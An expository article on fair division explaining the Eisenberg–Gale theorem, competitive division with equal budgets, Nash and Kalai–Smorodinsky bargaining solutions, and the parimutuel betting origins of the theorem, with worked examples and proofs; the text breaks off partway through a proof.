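# The Eisenberg–Gale theorem and the Nash bargaining solution: why competitive utilities are unique for goods and not for bads

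## Dividing goods with equal budgets of artificial money

The Eisenberg–Gale theorem is a result in mathematical economics that connects two ways of dividing goods. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale proved it in 1959 for a market where buyers with fixed budgets compete for fixed supplies of goods. People can receive money, face prices and buy what they like best, or they can bargain and reach the deal given by a formula that John Nash proposed in 1950. For a wide range of preferences, each person gets exactly the same utility either way. Much of the current interest in the theorem comes from fair division, the study of how people with equal claims, such as siblings inheriting heirlooms or a divorcing couple, should divide something.

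Two people have to divide three goods, a, b and c, and they disagree about which goods matter most. Each good can be split in any proportion. Nobody owns any of the goods yet, and neither person has money of their own to buy the other out. The problem is to decide how much of each good each person should get.

### Utilities and the efficiency frontier

A *good* is an item of which a person wants more. Choose units so that there is exactly one unit of each good, and write $x_{ij}$ for the amount of good $j$ that person $i$ receives. An *allocation* is a list of all these amounts, which must add up to one for each good. With *linear utility*, person $i$ attaches a fixed number $u_{ij} \geq 0$ to a unit of good $j$ and gets

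$$U_i = \sum_j u_{ij}\,x_{ij}.$$

Half a good is then worth half as much as the whole, whatever else the person holds. This restriction rules out cases such as a left shoe and a right shoe, but it makes preferences easy to ask for. Visitors to Spliddit and Adjusted Winner, two websites that compute fair divisions, spread a fixed number of points over the items, and the points serve as the $u_{ij}$. In *Competitive division of a mixed manna*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017) cite the tens of thousands of people who have used such sites since 2014 as evidence that the simplification is workable.

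The same paper contains an example with two people, agent 1 and agent 2, whose numbers, with the minus signs removed, are these:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

An allocation's *utility profile* is the pair $(U_1, U_2)$ it produces. Cutting every good in half gives (2.5, 2). If agent 1 then trades its half of a for agent 2's half of b, agent 1 loses 0.5 and gains 1.5, agent 2 loses 0.5 and gains 1, and the profile becomes (3.5, 2.5). An allocation is *Pareto efficient* when no other allocation makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, so the equal split is not efficient. *Fair Allocation Rules* (Thomson 2007), a survey of the field, treats this conflict between equal division and efficiency as the reason to look for other criteria, since equal division is the obvious answer only when there is a single good. The *efficiency frontier*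 is the set of utility profiles of all efficient allocations.

With two people, we can find the frontier by sorting the goods from highest to lowest ratio $u_{1j}/u_{2j}$, which is 3 for b, 1 for c and 1/2 for a. We start with agent 2 holding all the goods and pass them to agent 1 in that order.

| Agent 1 holds | $U_1$ | $U_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 4 |
| b | 3 | 3 |
| b, c | 4 | 2 |
| a, b, c | 5 | 0 |

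These four profiles are the corners of the frontier. Gradually transferring a good from agent 2 to agent 1 moves the profile along a straight line between two corners. For example, when agent 1 holds a share $t$ of c, the profile is $(3+t,\ 3-t)$. For each unit of utility that agent 1 gains, agent 2 loses a third of a unit on the first edge, one unit on the second and two on the third, so the frontier bulges outwards.

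The order matters because it shows which trades would benefit both agents. Suppose agent 1 holds some of a and agent 2 holds some of b. If they swap a small amount $\varepsilon$ of a for $\varepsilon$ of b, agent 1 gains $2\varepsilon$ and agent 2 gains $\varepsilon$. Such a trade, in suitable proportions, is available whenever agent 1 holds some of a good with a lower ratio and agent 2 holds some of a good with a higher one. An allocation that leaves no such trade must cut the sorted list at some point, with everything before the cut going to agent 1 and everything after it to agent 2. At most one good is shared, unless two ratios are equal. Brânzei and Sandomirskiy (2019), in *Algorithms for Competitive Division of Chores*, base an algorithm on the same structure, with the order reversed because their items are burdens.

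They also give a second description of efficiency, which confirms that every point on the path is efficient. For any positive weights $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, an allocation that maximizes $\tau_1 U_1 + \tau_2 U_2$ must be efficient, because any change that helped one person and hurt nobody would raise the weighted sum. Since utilities are linear, the sum is largest when each good goes to whoever has the larger $\tau_i u_{ij}$. With equal weights, agent 1 gets b, agent 2 gets a, and c can be split in any way because both value it at 1. These allocations make up the whole edge from (3, 3) to (4, 2), where the utilities add up to 6. Other weights give the other edges and the corners.

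Efficiency alone does little to determine how to divide the goods. The profile (0, 4), where agent 2 gets everything, is on the frontier, and the *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) call the criterion "not very decisive". Maximizing the plain sum of utilities does not help either, because the two rows of the table have no common scale. Multiplying agent 2's row by ten leaves agent 2's preferences unchanged, but the largest sum then comes from giving agent 2 all three goods.

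### Prices and equal budgets

Brânzei and Sandomirskiy trace a way out to Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*: give each person one unit of "virtual" money and look for prices at which people's own choices exactly use up the goods. A *competitive division* consists of a price $p_j$ for each good and an allocation such that

- each person's bundle has the highest utility among all the bundles that cost at most 1, that is, with $\sum_j p_j x_{ij} \leq 1$;
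- the bundles together exhaust the supply of every good.

Economists also call this a *competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*. The money has no use outside the exercise, so people who want more of the goods spend all of it. With $n$ people, total spending is $n$, and since there is one unit of each good, the prices also add up to $n$.

With linear utility it is easy to see what people buy. One unit of money spent on good $j$ brings person $i$ a utility of $u_{ij}/p_j$, which Mehta, in *Fair Division of Divisibles via Competitive Equilibrium*, a set of lecture slides, calls "bang per buck". Rewriting utility in terms of spending gives

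$$U_i = \sum_j \frac{u_{ij}}{p_j}\,(p_j x_{ij}) \;\leq\; \max_k \frac{u_{ik}}{p_k},$$

because the amounts in brackets add up to at most 1. The two sides are equal exactly when the person spends the whole budget and spends it only on goods with the highest ratio.

Try this on the example with a price of 2/3 for each good. Agent 1 gets most for the money from b and agent 2 from a, so each wants one and a half units of a good of which there is only one, and nobody wants any c. These prices are wrong. At prices of 2/3, 1 and 1/3 for a, b and c the mismatch disappears: agent 1 can spend the whole budget on b, and agent 2 can spend it on a and c. Agent 1 now gets 3 per unit of money from b or c and only 1.5 from a; agent 2 gets 3 from a or c and only 1 from b. Neither has anything better to buy, nothing remains unsold, and the profile is (3, 3). (That the two numbers are equal is an accident of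 scale. Double agent 2's row and the same allocation gives (3, 6).)

The general version, in which each buyer $i$ has a fixed budget $B_i$ and budgets may differ, is the *Fisher market*. It is named after Irving Fisher, whose 1891 doctoral thesis at Yale included a hydraulic machine for calculating equilibrium prices. *How to Compute Equilibrium Prices in 1891* (Brainard and Scarf, 2000) simulates the machine and shows how it could compute them. Equal budgets are the case that matters for fairness among people with equal claims. Artificial money can be avoided by giving everybody $1/n$ of each good and letting them trade at the market prices, which leads to what Thomson calls an equal-division Walrasian allocation. Since the prices add up to $n$, each person's initial share is worth 1, and everyone faces the same choices as before.

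### Why nobody has grounds for complaint

An allocation is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle, which for linear utilities means $\sum_j u_{ij}x_{ij} \geq \sum_j u_{ij}x_{kj}$ for every pair $i$, $k$. A competitive division with equal budgets is always envy-free, because person $k$'s bundle cost at most 1, so person $i$ could have bought it and chose something at least as good. In the example, agent 1 values b at 3 and the other bundle at 2, while agent 2 values a and c together at 3 and b at 1. Each person compares bundles using only their own utilities, so no common scale is needed.

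The argument does not depend on the shape of the utilities either. *Competitive Equilibrium in Labor Economies through the Lens of Goods and Chores* (2026) extends it to a two-sided market, in which users pay for tasks and workers perform them. Equal budgets also give envy-freeness there for any utility function.

According to Thomson, the economist Duncan Foley introduced the no-envy test to the literature in 1967, although Jan Tinbergen had already described it in 1953, after conversations with the physicist Ehrenfest. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin's ideal of equality of resources, from 1981, also "relies heavily" on the test, according to an *Editors' Note* to a later essay by Varian.

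The division also guarantees everyone a *fair share*, meaning a bundle at least as good to them as $1/n$ of every good. An equal split costs each person $1/n$ of the sum of the prices, which is their budget of 1, so everyone can afford it. In the example, both agents get a utility of 3, compared with 2.5 and 2 from the equal split. Mehta reaches the same conclusion without prices. Summing person $i$'s no-envy inequalities over all $n$ bundles, including $i$'s own, gives $nU_i \geq \sum_j u_{ij}$, which is the fair-share condition. So when utilities are linear, any envy-free division of all the goods gives everyone a fair share. The converse also holds for two people, because someone who has at least half the total value cannot prefer the remainder, but it can fail for three. For example, if persons 1 and 2 care only about b and person 3 only about a, person 3 could get all of a, person 1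 a third of b and person 2 two thirds of b. Everyone would then have at least a fair share, but person 1 would envy person 2.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues argue for efficiency by contradiction. They suppose that some other allocation makes one person strictly better off and nobody worse off.

1. The person who gains must be getting a bundle that costs more than 1, since otherwise it was affordable all along and that person would have bought it.
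2. Everyone else must be getting a bundle that costs at least 1. If a bundle just as good as the old one cost less, its owner could have bought it, spent the change on some more of a good, and ended up better off than with the supposedly best bundle.
3. Adding up, the new bundles cost more than $n$ in total. But they contain the same goods as the old ones, one unit of each, and those cost exactly $n$.

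Perhaps the most serious complaint against the competitive division of goods is that it can leave someone with only their fair share while others get more. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017), in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, give a family of examples, the smallest of which has three people and two goods. Person 1 likes only the first good, person 2 only the second, and person 3 likes both equally. The competitive price of each good is 3/2. The two specialists each buy two thirds of their favourite good, twice their fair share. The flexible person gets a third of each good, which is exactly the fair share.

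The rival egalitarian rule equalises, as far as possible, the fraction of the total value that each person receives, and here it gives everyone half. The four authors think this is too generous to person 3, who would get more than a third of every good. They also point out that the specialists, persons 1 and 2, do not need person 3. If all three started with a third of each good, persons 1 and 2 could swap with each other and each have two thirds of the good they want. Person 3 contributes nothing to that trade and, under the competitive division, gains nothing from it. The mathematics does not settle whether it is fair to reward person 3's flexibility.

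### Two puzzles

The definition of a competitive division refers to goods, prices and budgets, but by the Eisenberg–Gale theorem the shape of the feasible set of utility profiles is enough to find the competitive profile. It is the one with the largest product of utilities (9, at (3, 3) in the example). Nash's formula selects the same profile for a bargain in which people who fail to agree get nothing, and it is not obvious why shoppers with artificial money should end up where bargainers do. A second puzzle is why the results are so different for chores, items that harm whoever takes them but that somebody has to take. The definition carries over easily, with prices becoming payments and the budget becoming a sum that each person must earn. But while goods always have a single competitive profile, the table above has four when its numbers measure harm instead of benefit. Competitive divisions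 of chores are also probably harder to compute. For goods, there are algorithms whose number of arithmetic steps grows only polynomially with the numbers of people and items, however large the numbers in the table. For chores, *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) proves that finding even one competitive division is as hard as any problem in CLS, a class whose hardest problems probably have no fast algorithm.

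## The Nash bargaining solution

Suppose the two agents negotiate instead of using artificial money. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) set out to determine how much two people in that position should expect to gain, assuming that both are rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. His example closely resembles dividing goods. Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and can barter but have no money, and the utility of a collection is the sum of the utilities of its objects.

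| Object | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |
| book | Bill | 2 | 4 |

Without a trade, Bill has a utility of 12 and Jack has 6. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack the ball, whip, bat and book for the pen, toy and knife, so Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The rows above are ordered from the highest ratio of Bill's utility to Jack's to the lowest. After the trade, Bill holds the knife and everything above it, and Jack holds the rest, so the outcome is efficient for the same reason as with goods a, b and c. Many other trades are efficient, but this one has the largest product of gains, 12 × 5 = 60.

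A *bargaining problem* consists of a set $S$ of utility profiles that people can reach by agreement and a *disagreement point* $d$, the profile they get if they don't agree. Nash assumed that $S$ is compact (bounded, with its boundary included) and convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its points), and that some agreement would benefit both people. Bill and Jack's disagreement point is (12, 6). When nobody owns the goods yet, failing to agree leaves everyone with nothing, so $d = (0, 0)$.

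For goods a, b and c, $S$ is the polygon with corners (0, 0), (0, 4), (3, 3), (4, 2) and (5, 0). It extends down to (0, 0) because people can leave any part of a good unused. It is convex because a mixture of two allocations, say 30% of one and 70% of the other, is also an allocation, and linear utilities mix in the same proportions.

A *bargaining solution* is a rule $F$ that assigns to every such $S$ one profile $F(S)$ in it. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the profile with the largest *Nash product*,

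$$\prod_i (U_i - d_i).$$

In the example, the product rises from 0 to 9 along the first edge of the frontier. On the second edge it equals $(3+t)(3-t) = 9 - t^2$, and on the third it falls from 8 to 0. The largest value is therefore 9, at (3, 3).

This result depends on the disagreement point. If the agents had to split every good equally when they failed to agree, $d$ would be (2.5, 2), and the product of gains would be largest at (3.25, 2.75). In general, the bargaining solution matches the market outcome only when the disagreement point is zero.

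### Four axioms

Nash did not start from the product. He listed properties that a reasonable solution should have and proved that only one solution has them all. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states them for any number of people. With $d = 0$ they are:

- Efficiency: $F(S)$ is Pareto efficient among the profiles in $S$.
- Symmetry: if exchanging people's utilities in every possible way leaves $S$ unchanged, everyone gets the same utility in $F(S)$.
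- Scale invariance: multiplying person $i$'s utilities by $\lambda_i > 0$, for each $i$, multiplies person $i$'s utility in the solution by $\lambda_i$ and changes nothing else.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if $S \subseteq T$ and $F(T)$ is in $S$, then $F(S) = F(T)$.

The third axiom avoids the problem with adding up utilities. Multiplying agent 2's row by ten multiplies every Nash product by ten, so the same allocation still has the largest product.

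The fourth axiom is the controversial one. Nash defended it by imagining two people who would settle on $F(T)$ if all of $T$ were open to them. Since $F(T)$ lies in $S$, they should be willing to agree beforehand not to pursue anything outside $S$, which leaves them bargaining over $S$.

The Nash solution satisfies all four axioms. Raising one person's utility without lowering anyone else's raises the product. In a symmetric set, swapping people's utilities in the best profile gives another profile in the set with the same product. Since there is only one best profile (shown below), everyone's utility in it must be equal. We have just seen that scale invariance holds. Finally, the profile with the largest product in $T$ also has the largest product in any subset of $T$ that contains that profile.

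### Why only the product works

This argument covers $n$ people, with $d = 0$ and no negative utilities. Because $S$ is compact, some profile in it has the largest product of utilities, $P$. If two different profiles $u$ and $v$ both had product $P$, their midpoint would also be in $S$, because $S$ is convex. Since $(u_i + v_i)/2 \geq \sqrt{u_i v_i}$, with strict inequality wherever $u_i \neq v_i$, the midpoint's product would exceed $P$. This is impossible, so only one profile, $u^*$, has the largest product.

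Now let $F$ be any solution that satisfies the four axioms.

1. Divide each person's utilities by $u^*_i$. The best profile becomes $(1, \dots, 1)$, with a product of 1. By scale invariance, it is enough to show that $F$ selects this profile in the rescaled set $S'$. In the example, dividing by 3 turns the corners of the frontier into (0, 4/3), (1, 1), (4/3, 2/3) and (5/3, 0).
2. No profile in $S'$ has utilities that add up to more than $n$. Suppose that $v$ did. Moving a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way from $(1, \dots, 1)$ towards $v$ stays inside $S'$, by convexity, and the product there is
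$$\prod_i \bigl(1 + \varepsilon(v_i - 1)\bigr) = 1 + \varepsilon\Bigl(\sum_i v_i - n\Bigr) + \text{terms of order } \varepsilon^2.$$
For small $\varepsilon$ this exceeds 1, although 1 was the largest product. In the example the four sums are 4/3, 2, 2 and 5/3, none of them above 2.
3. Let $T$ be the set of all profiles without negative utilities whose sum is at most $n$. This set is symmetric, so everyone gets the same utility in $F(T)$, and by efficiency that utility is 1.
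4. $S'$ lies inside $T$ and contains $(1, \dots, 1)$. By independence, $F(S') = (1, \dots, 1)$, and undoing the rescaling gives $F(S) = u^*$.

All the axioms are necessary. For instance, the rule that always chooses the disagreement point satisfies every axiom except efficiency. Dropping symmetry or independence allows the alternatives discussed below.

A bargaining game also leads to the Nash product, without using axioms. Two people take turns proposing a profile, and each round of delay multiplies both utilities by a factor $\delta$ slightly below 1. In equilibrium, person 1 always proposes some $x$ and person 2 some $y$, and each offers the other exactly what the other would get by waiting a round: $x_2 = \delta y_2$ and $y_1 = \delta x_1$. Then $x_1x_2 = \delta x_1y_2 = y_1y_2$, so both proposals have the same Nash product. As $\delta$ approaches 1, the proposals converge, and distinct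 efficient profiles with equal products can converge only to the profile that maximizes the product. Kıbrıs credits this result to Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986).

### Unequal bargaining power

Without the symmetry axiom, people may have different weights. The *weighted Nash solution* maximizes

$$\prod_i (U_i - d_i)^{w_i},$$

where $w_i$ stands for person $i$'s bargaining power. According to Kıbrıs, these are the solutions that satisfy the other three axioms. If agent 1 has twice the weight of agent 2, the quantity to maximize is $U_1^2U_2$. It equals 27 at (3, 3) and reaches its maximum of 32 at (4, 2), so agent 1 gets c as well as b. One can also think of $U_1^2U_2$ as an ordinary Nash product for three people, two of whom bargain on agent 1's side and share agent 1's utility.

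### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept the first three axioms and replaced the fourth. Their solution gives every agent the same fraction of the agent's maximum utility among agreements that leave no one worse off than at $d$, and makes that fraction as large as possible. The agents' maxima are 5 and 4, so the solution lies where the line $U_2 = \tfrac{4}{5}U_1$ meets the frontier, at (10/3, 8/3). Agent 1 gets b and a third of c, and both agents get two thirds of their maximum. The Nash product is 80/9, slightly less than 9.

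For goods, this is the egalitarian rule that gave the flexible person half of everything, except where equal fractions would waste something. *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2016) identifies it, for two people, with the rule behind the Adjusted Winner website.

The replacement axiom is *individual monotonicity*: if the feasible set grows and the other people's maxima stay the same, person $i$ must not lose. The proof for two people reverses Nash's construction. After the maxima are scaled to 1, the solution has the form $(x, x)$. The smaller set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), $(x, x)$ and (0, 1) is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry select $(x, x)$ there. The full set contains this set and has the same maxima, so by monotonicity neither person can get less than $x$. Since $(x, x)$ is efficient in the full set, neither can get more.

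Changing agent 2's values shows where the two solutions differ. Agent 1's values stay at 1, 3 and 1.

| Agent 2's values for a, b, c | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | (3, 3) | (3.33, 2.67) |
| 5/2, 1, 1/2 | (4, 2.5) | (3.46, 2.77) |
| 2, 0, 1 | (3, 3) | (3.75, 2.25) |

The second row is a case against the Nash solution. The corner (4, 2) moves up to (4, 2.5) and the other corners do not move, so every previously feasible profile remains feasible and each agent's maximum utility is unchanged. Yet agent 2's utility falls from 3 to 2.5 under the Nash solution, while both agents gain under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

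But the feasible set grew here because agent 2's tastes changed, and a person whose tastes have changed cannot easily complain about getting less than before. A fairer test keeps tastes fixed and adds goods. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that, with linear utilities, adding goods never makes anyone worse off under the Nash solution, but it can under the egalitarian rule when there are three or more people.

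In their example, three people each value a different one of the goods a, b and c at 3 and the other two at 1. Everyone gets their favourite, worth 3 out of a possible 5. A fourth good, d, is then added, worth 4 to persons 2 and 3 and nothing to person 1. The Nash solution splits d equally between persons 2 and 3 and leaves the rest of the allocation unchanged. This gives each of them 5 out of a possible 9, a smaller fraction than person 1's 3/5. The egalitarian rule equalizes the fractions by taking some of a from person 1, so adding d lowers person 1's utility from 3 to about 2.80.

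### Is independence fair?

The last row of the table shows the main objection to independence of irrelevant alternatives. Agent 2 has lost interest in b, which removes every profile with $U_2$ above 3 and leaves the rest of the frontier unchanged. Agent 2's highest possible utility falls from 4 to 3, but the Nash solution does not move, so agent 2 now gets the best outcome still available. In a version that goes back to Luce and Raiffa, recounted in *Reconsidering Conflict and Cooperation*, player 2's highest possible payoff falls from 100 to 50, and the Nash solution gives player 2 50 before and after the change. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, quote Thomson's form of the complaint: if the lost options were all good for one person, "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?"

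Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, agent 2 receives none of b, and the only effect of their valuing b is to give them a larger share of c. Someone whose true values are 2, 0 and 1 could therefore report 2, 1 and 1 and raise their true utility from 2.25 to 2.67. Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that under the egalitarian rule people generally gain by slightly overstating the value of goods they will not get. Under the competitive rule, which for goods is the Nash solution, a small misreport of this kind affects nobody. People can still gain by misreporting their values for the goods they do receive, but whether to overstate or understate them depends on everybody's values.

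Other replies drop the axiom. In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti concedes that independence is hard to defend as a rule for a fair arbitrator. He starts from the weaker idea that the arbitrator's choice is unfair if some feasible profile, perhaps after swapping the two people's utilities, is better for both. This test makes sense only if the two utilities are in the same unit, which the arbitrator cannot check. A careful arbitrator therefore wants a choice that passes the test whatever the units, and Mariotti proves that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant solution that does.

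Half of the proof follows because exchanging utilities does not change their product, and no feasible profile has a larger product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky profile (10/3, 8/3) illustrates the other half. If the right unit for agent 1 multiplies that agent's numbers by 0.895, this profile becomes about (2.98, 2.67), and (3, 3) becomes about (2.69, 3). Exchanging the utilities in the second profile gives (3, 2.69), which is better for both agents than (2.98, 2.67). The argument should not persuade anyone who thinks that comparing two people's utilities is meaningless, but it does answer the objection that the Nash solution has nothing to do with fairness.

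A third approach, due to Lensberg, lets the number of people vary. If some people take their agreed utilities and leave, the others should agree on the same utilities for themselves as before when they bargain over what remains possible. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds (2023)* lists this condition, multilateral stability, as a substitute for independence in deriving the Nash solution.

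### Utilities and risk

Nash's utilities reflect how willing each person is to gamble, which the division problem does not specify. Kıbrıs notes the general consequence that a person gets more when the opponent becomes more risk-averse. Nash took these utilities from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under uncertainty, in which the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This also let him assume a convex feasible set, since people can toss a coin between two agreements.

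The points a person spreads over heirlooms show only which bundles that person prefers, not how they would choose between gambles. $U_i$ and $\sqrt{U_i}$ rank all bundles in the same order, but replacing one with the other for one person can change which division maximizes the product of utilities. The division model avoids this ambiguity by adopting the convention that doubling a bundle doubles its utility. This rules out the square root and leaves only the choice of unit, which doesn't affect the Nash solution. In this sense, the results of Bogomolnaia and colleagues depend only on preferences over bundles.

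(3, 3) is therefore Nash's bargaining solution, as he intended it, only if both agents are indifferent between getting a share $t$ of any bundle for sure and getting the whole bundle with probability $t$. For other agents, maximizing the product of linear utilities is a division rule that uses Nash's formula, but the utilities don't have the meaning he gave them.

When two people want one indivisible item, the Nash solution is to toss a coin. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) objects that an arbitrator who maximizes expected utility can never strictly prefer the toss to both of its possible results. It proposes instead to scale each person's utility to run from 0 at disagreement to 1 at the best alternative, and then maximize the sum. In the running example this also selects (3, 3), with a sum of 1.35. The objection is much weaker when items are divisible, because cutting a cake in half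 is not a gamble. And if both people want a single divisible good, their scaled utilities add up to 1 however they divide it, so under this rule giving it all to one person is as good as sharing it.

### What "welfarist" means

A solution is *welfarist* if the utilities it selects depend only on the set of feasible utility profiles and the disagreement point. It makes no further difference what the items are, who gets them or what they would cost. If we cut good a into two halves and count them as separate items, the feasible set does not change, so the Nash solution stays at (3, 3). The rule that divides the goods as efficiently as possible while giving both agents the same number of items is not welfarist, because it produces (3.5, 2.5) with three items and (4, 2) with four.

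De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, considers welfarism too strong to assume from the start, because very different situations can have the same feasible set. In one of his examples, two risk-neutral people can share up to 4 dollars in whole dollars. In another, person 1 can get up to 16 dollars and person 2 up to 4. If lotteries are allowed and person 1's utility in the second example is measured in units of 4 dollars, the two feasible sets are identical, and the Nash solution is (2, 2) in both. This means 2 dollars each in the first example, and a coin toss between 16 dollars for person 1 and 4 dollars for person 2 in the second. The two people are in the same position only in the first example, but Nash's symmetry axiom applies to both.

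De Clippel recovers the Nash solution without assuming welfarism. He states the axioms in terms of outcomes and preferences, and adds an axiom that preferences over unavailable outcomes should not matter. Welfarism then follows from the axioms together.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues call the competitive approach "resourcist" because it starts from items and prices. For goods with linear utilities, the Eisenberg–Gale theorem shows that its outcome is still welfarist.

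## The Eisenberg–Gale theorem and its proof

The theorem began as a result about horse racing. In their 1959 paper, Eisenberg and Gale treated the final odds at a racetrack as a consensus of the bettors' opinions, with more influence for people who bet more. They set out the properties that such a consensus must have. Racetracks use *parimutuel* betting, which Joseph Oller invented in 1867, according to Freeman and Pennock's *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism* (2018). All bets go into one pot, and the people who picked the winner share it in proportion to their bets. If a fraction $\pi_j$ of the money is on horse $j$, each unit bet on $j$ returns $1/\pi_j$ when $j$ wins. Racetracks keep a percentage, but this lowers every return in the same proportion and doesn't change which horse is the best bet.

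### Bettors, beliefs and odds

The fractions $\pi_j$ add up to 1, so we can read them as the probabilities implied by the odds. Bettor $i$ has a budget $B_i$ and believes that horse $j$ will win with probability $q_{ij}$. The budgets add up to 1, and $\beta_{ij}$ is the amount that bettor $i$ bets on horse $j$. Brown and Lin (2003), in *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*, give Eisenberg and Gale's three conditions for an equilibrium:

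- Everyone bets their whole budget, so $\sum_j \beta_{ij} = B_i$.
- The money bet determines the odds, so $\pi_j = \sum_i \beta_{ij}$.
- If $\beta_{ij} > 0$, then $q_{ij}/\pi_j$ is at least as large as $q_{ik}/\pi_k$ for every other horse $k$.

The ratio $q_{ij}/\pi_j$ is the return that bettor $i$ expects from a unit of money on horse $j$, so the last condition means that people bet only where their expected return is highest. The bets and the odds depend on each other. Freeman and Pennock suggest imagining that each bettor has a proxy who knows the bettor's beliefs and keeps switching the money to the best horse as the odds change. In equilibrium, no proxy wants to switch. Eisenberg and Gale proved that there is always exactly one set of equilibrium odds.

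If two bettors with equal budgets hold beliefs (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6) about two horses, the equilibrium odds are (0.5, 0.5). At those odds the first bettor expects a return of 1.6 from horse 1 and 0.4 from horse 2, while the second expects 0.8 and 1.2. They therefore back different horses, and each horse attracts half the money, which gives even odds. The average of the two beliefs, (0.6, 0.4), is not an equilibrium, because the bettors would still back different horses and their money would bring the odds back to (0.5, 0.5).

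This has an obvious weakness as a way of pooling opinions. The odds would still be even if the first bettor were certain that horse 1 will win. Worse, if the first bettor thinks both horses have the same chance, the odds are even whatever the second bettor believes, because the first is always willing to take the other side. Freeman and Pennock note that Eisenberg and Gale already knew that some people's beliefs may not affect the odds.

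Bettors can also gain by misreporting their beliefs. In an example from Freeman and Pennock, three bettors with one unit of money each believe that horse 1 will win with probability 0.4, 2/3 and 0.8, respectively. The equilibrium value of $\pi_1$ is 2/3, so the second bettor expects no profit. If that bettor reports 0.6 to the proxy, $\pi_1$ falls to 0.6, and the proxy bets half a unit on horse 1 at the better price. The bet pays 5/6 if horse 1 wins, which the bettor believes has probability 2/3, so the expected profit is 1/18. In simulations with forecasts from a real contest, Freeman and Pennock found that such opportunities were rare and mostly disappeared as the number of bettors grew.

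Brown and Lin study a large crowd of bettors with random beliefs, who arrive one at a time and each put a dollar on the horse with the highest expected return at the current odds. The odds converge to the Eisenberg–Gale equilibrium with probability 1. With two horses, at equilibrium a fraction $\pi_1$ of the crowd thinks horse 1's chance is higher than $\pi_1$. Suppose people's estimates of this chance have density $2q$ between 0 and 1, with an average of 2/3. The fraction of people above $\pi_1$ is $1 - \pi_1^2$, which equals $\pi_1$ at about 0.618, so the favourite attracts less money than the average opinion would justify. Brown and Lin prove the same for a family of distributions. They offer it as a partial explanation of the favourite–longshot bias, the common finding that bets on favourites return more on average than bets on outsiders.

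### From horses to goods

To turn the racetrack into a market, let good $j$ be the right to the whole pot if horse $j$ wins. Someone who has bet $\beta_{ij}$ on horse $j$ owns a share

$$x_{ij} = \frac{\beta_{ij}}{\pi_j}$$

of that right, so $\pi_j$ is its price. The pot contains one unit of money, so bettor $i$ expects to win $\sum_j q_{ij}x_{ij}$. This is a linear utility with $u_{ij} = q_{ij}$.

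The equilibrium conditions now describe a Fisher market, in which each good sells out because the bettors' shares of it add up to 1. Unlike beliefs, a person's values for the goods need not add up to 1, but we can rescale them to add up to 1 without changing the person's preferences, so any linear Fisher market is equivalent to a racetrack.

Eisenberg and Gale found the equilibrium by maximizing a function, which in the language of goods gives the *Eisenberg–Gale program*:

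$$\text{maximize}\quad \sum_i B_i \log U_i \qquad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_{ij} \leq 1 \text{ for every } j, \quad x_{ij} \geq 0,$$

where $U_i = \sum_j u_{ij}x_{ij}$ as before. The prices do not appear in it, and there is no constraint on what anybody spends. The budgets serve only as weights on the logarithms. When they are all equal, the objective is the logarithm of the Nash product with disagreement point zero, multiplied by a constant. Otherwise it is the logarithm of the weighted product from the weighted Nash solution, with budgets as bargaining power.

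**Theorem.** *Suppose that every person values some good and somebody values each good. Then an allocation solves the Eisenberg–Gale program if and only if, at some prices, it is a competitive equilibrium with budgets $B_i$.*

*Matching Markets* (2021) gives a reason for using the budgets as weights. If a buyer with budget $B$ splits into two buyers with the same tastes and budgets $B'$ and $B''$, nothing real has changed, so the two should together receive what the original buyer would have received. The program ensures this because the best way to divide a bundle of utility $U$ between the two is in proportion to their budgets, and their terms then add up to $B\log U$ plus a constant that does not depend on the allocation. At the racetrack, this means nobody gains by betting under several false names, a property Freeman and Pennock call sybilproofness. For races with two outcomes, they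 prove that the Eisenberg–Gale equilibrium is, outside some extreme cases, the only betting mechanism that combines sybilproofness with envy-freeness, efficiency and three other basic requirements.

### Who has the strongest claim to a good?

The program has a solution. Gao and Kroer (2020) point out in *First-order methods for large-scale market equilibrium computation* that we only need to consider allocations at least as good as some allocation with positive utilities, such as the equal split. These form a compact set on which the objective is continuous. Let $x$ be a solution and $U_i$ the resulting utilities, which must all be positive.

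Giving person $i$ a small extra amount $\varepsilon$ of good $j$ would raise $U_i$ by $u_{ij}\varepsilon$, and $B_i\log U_i$ by approximately

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{B_i u_{ij}}{U_i}.$$

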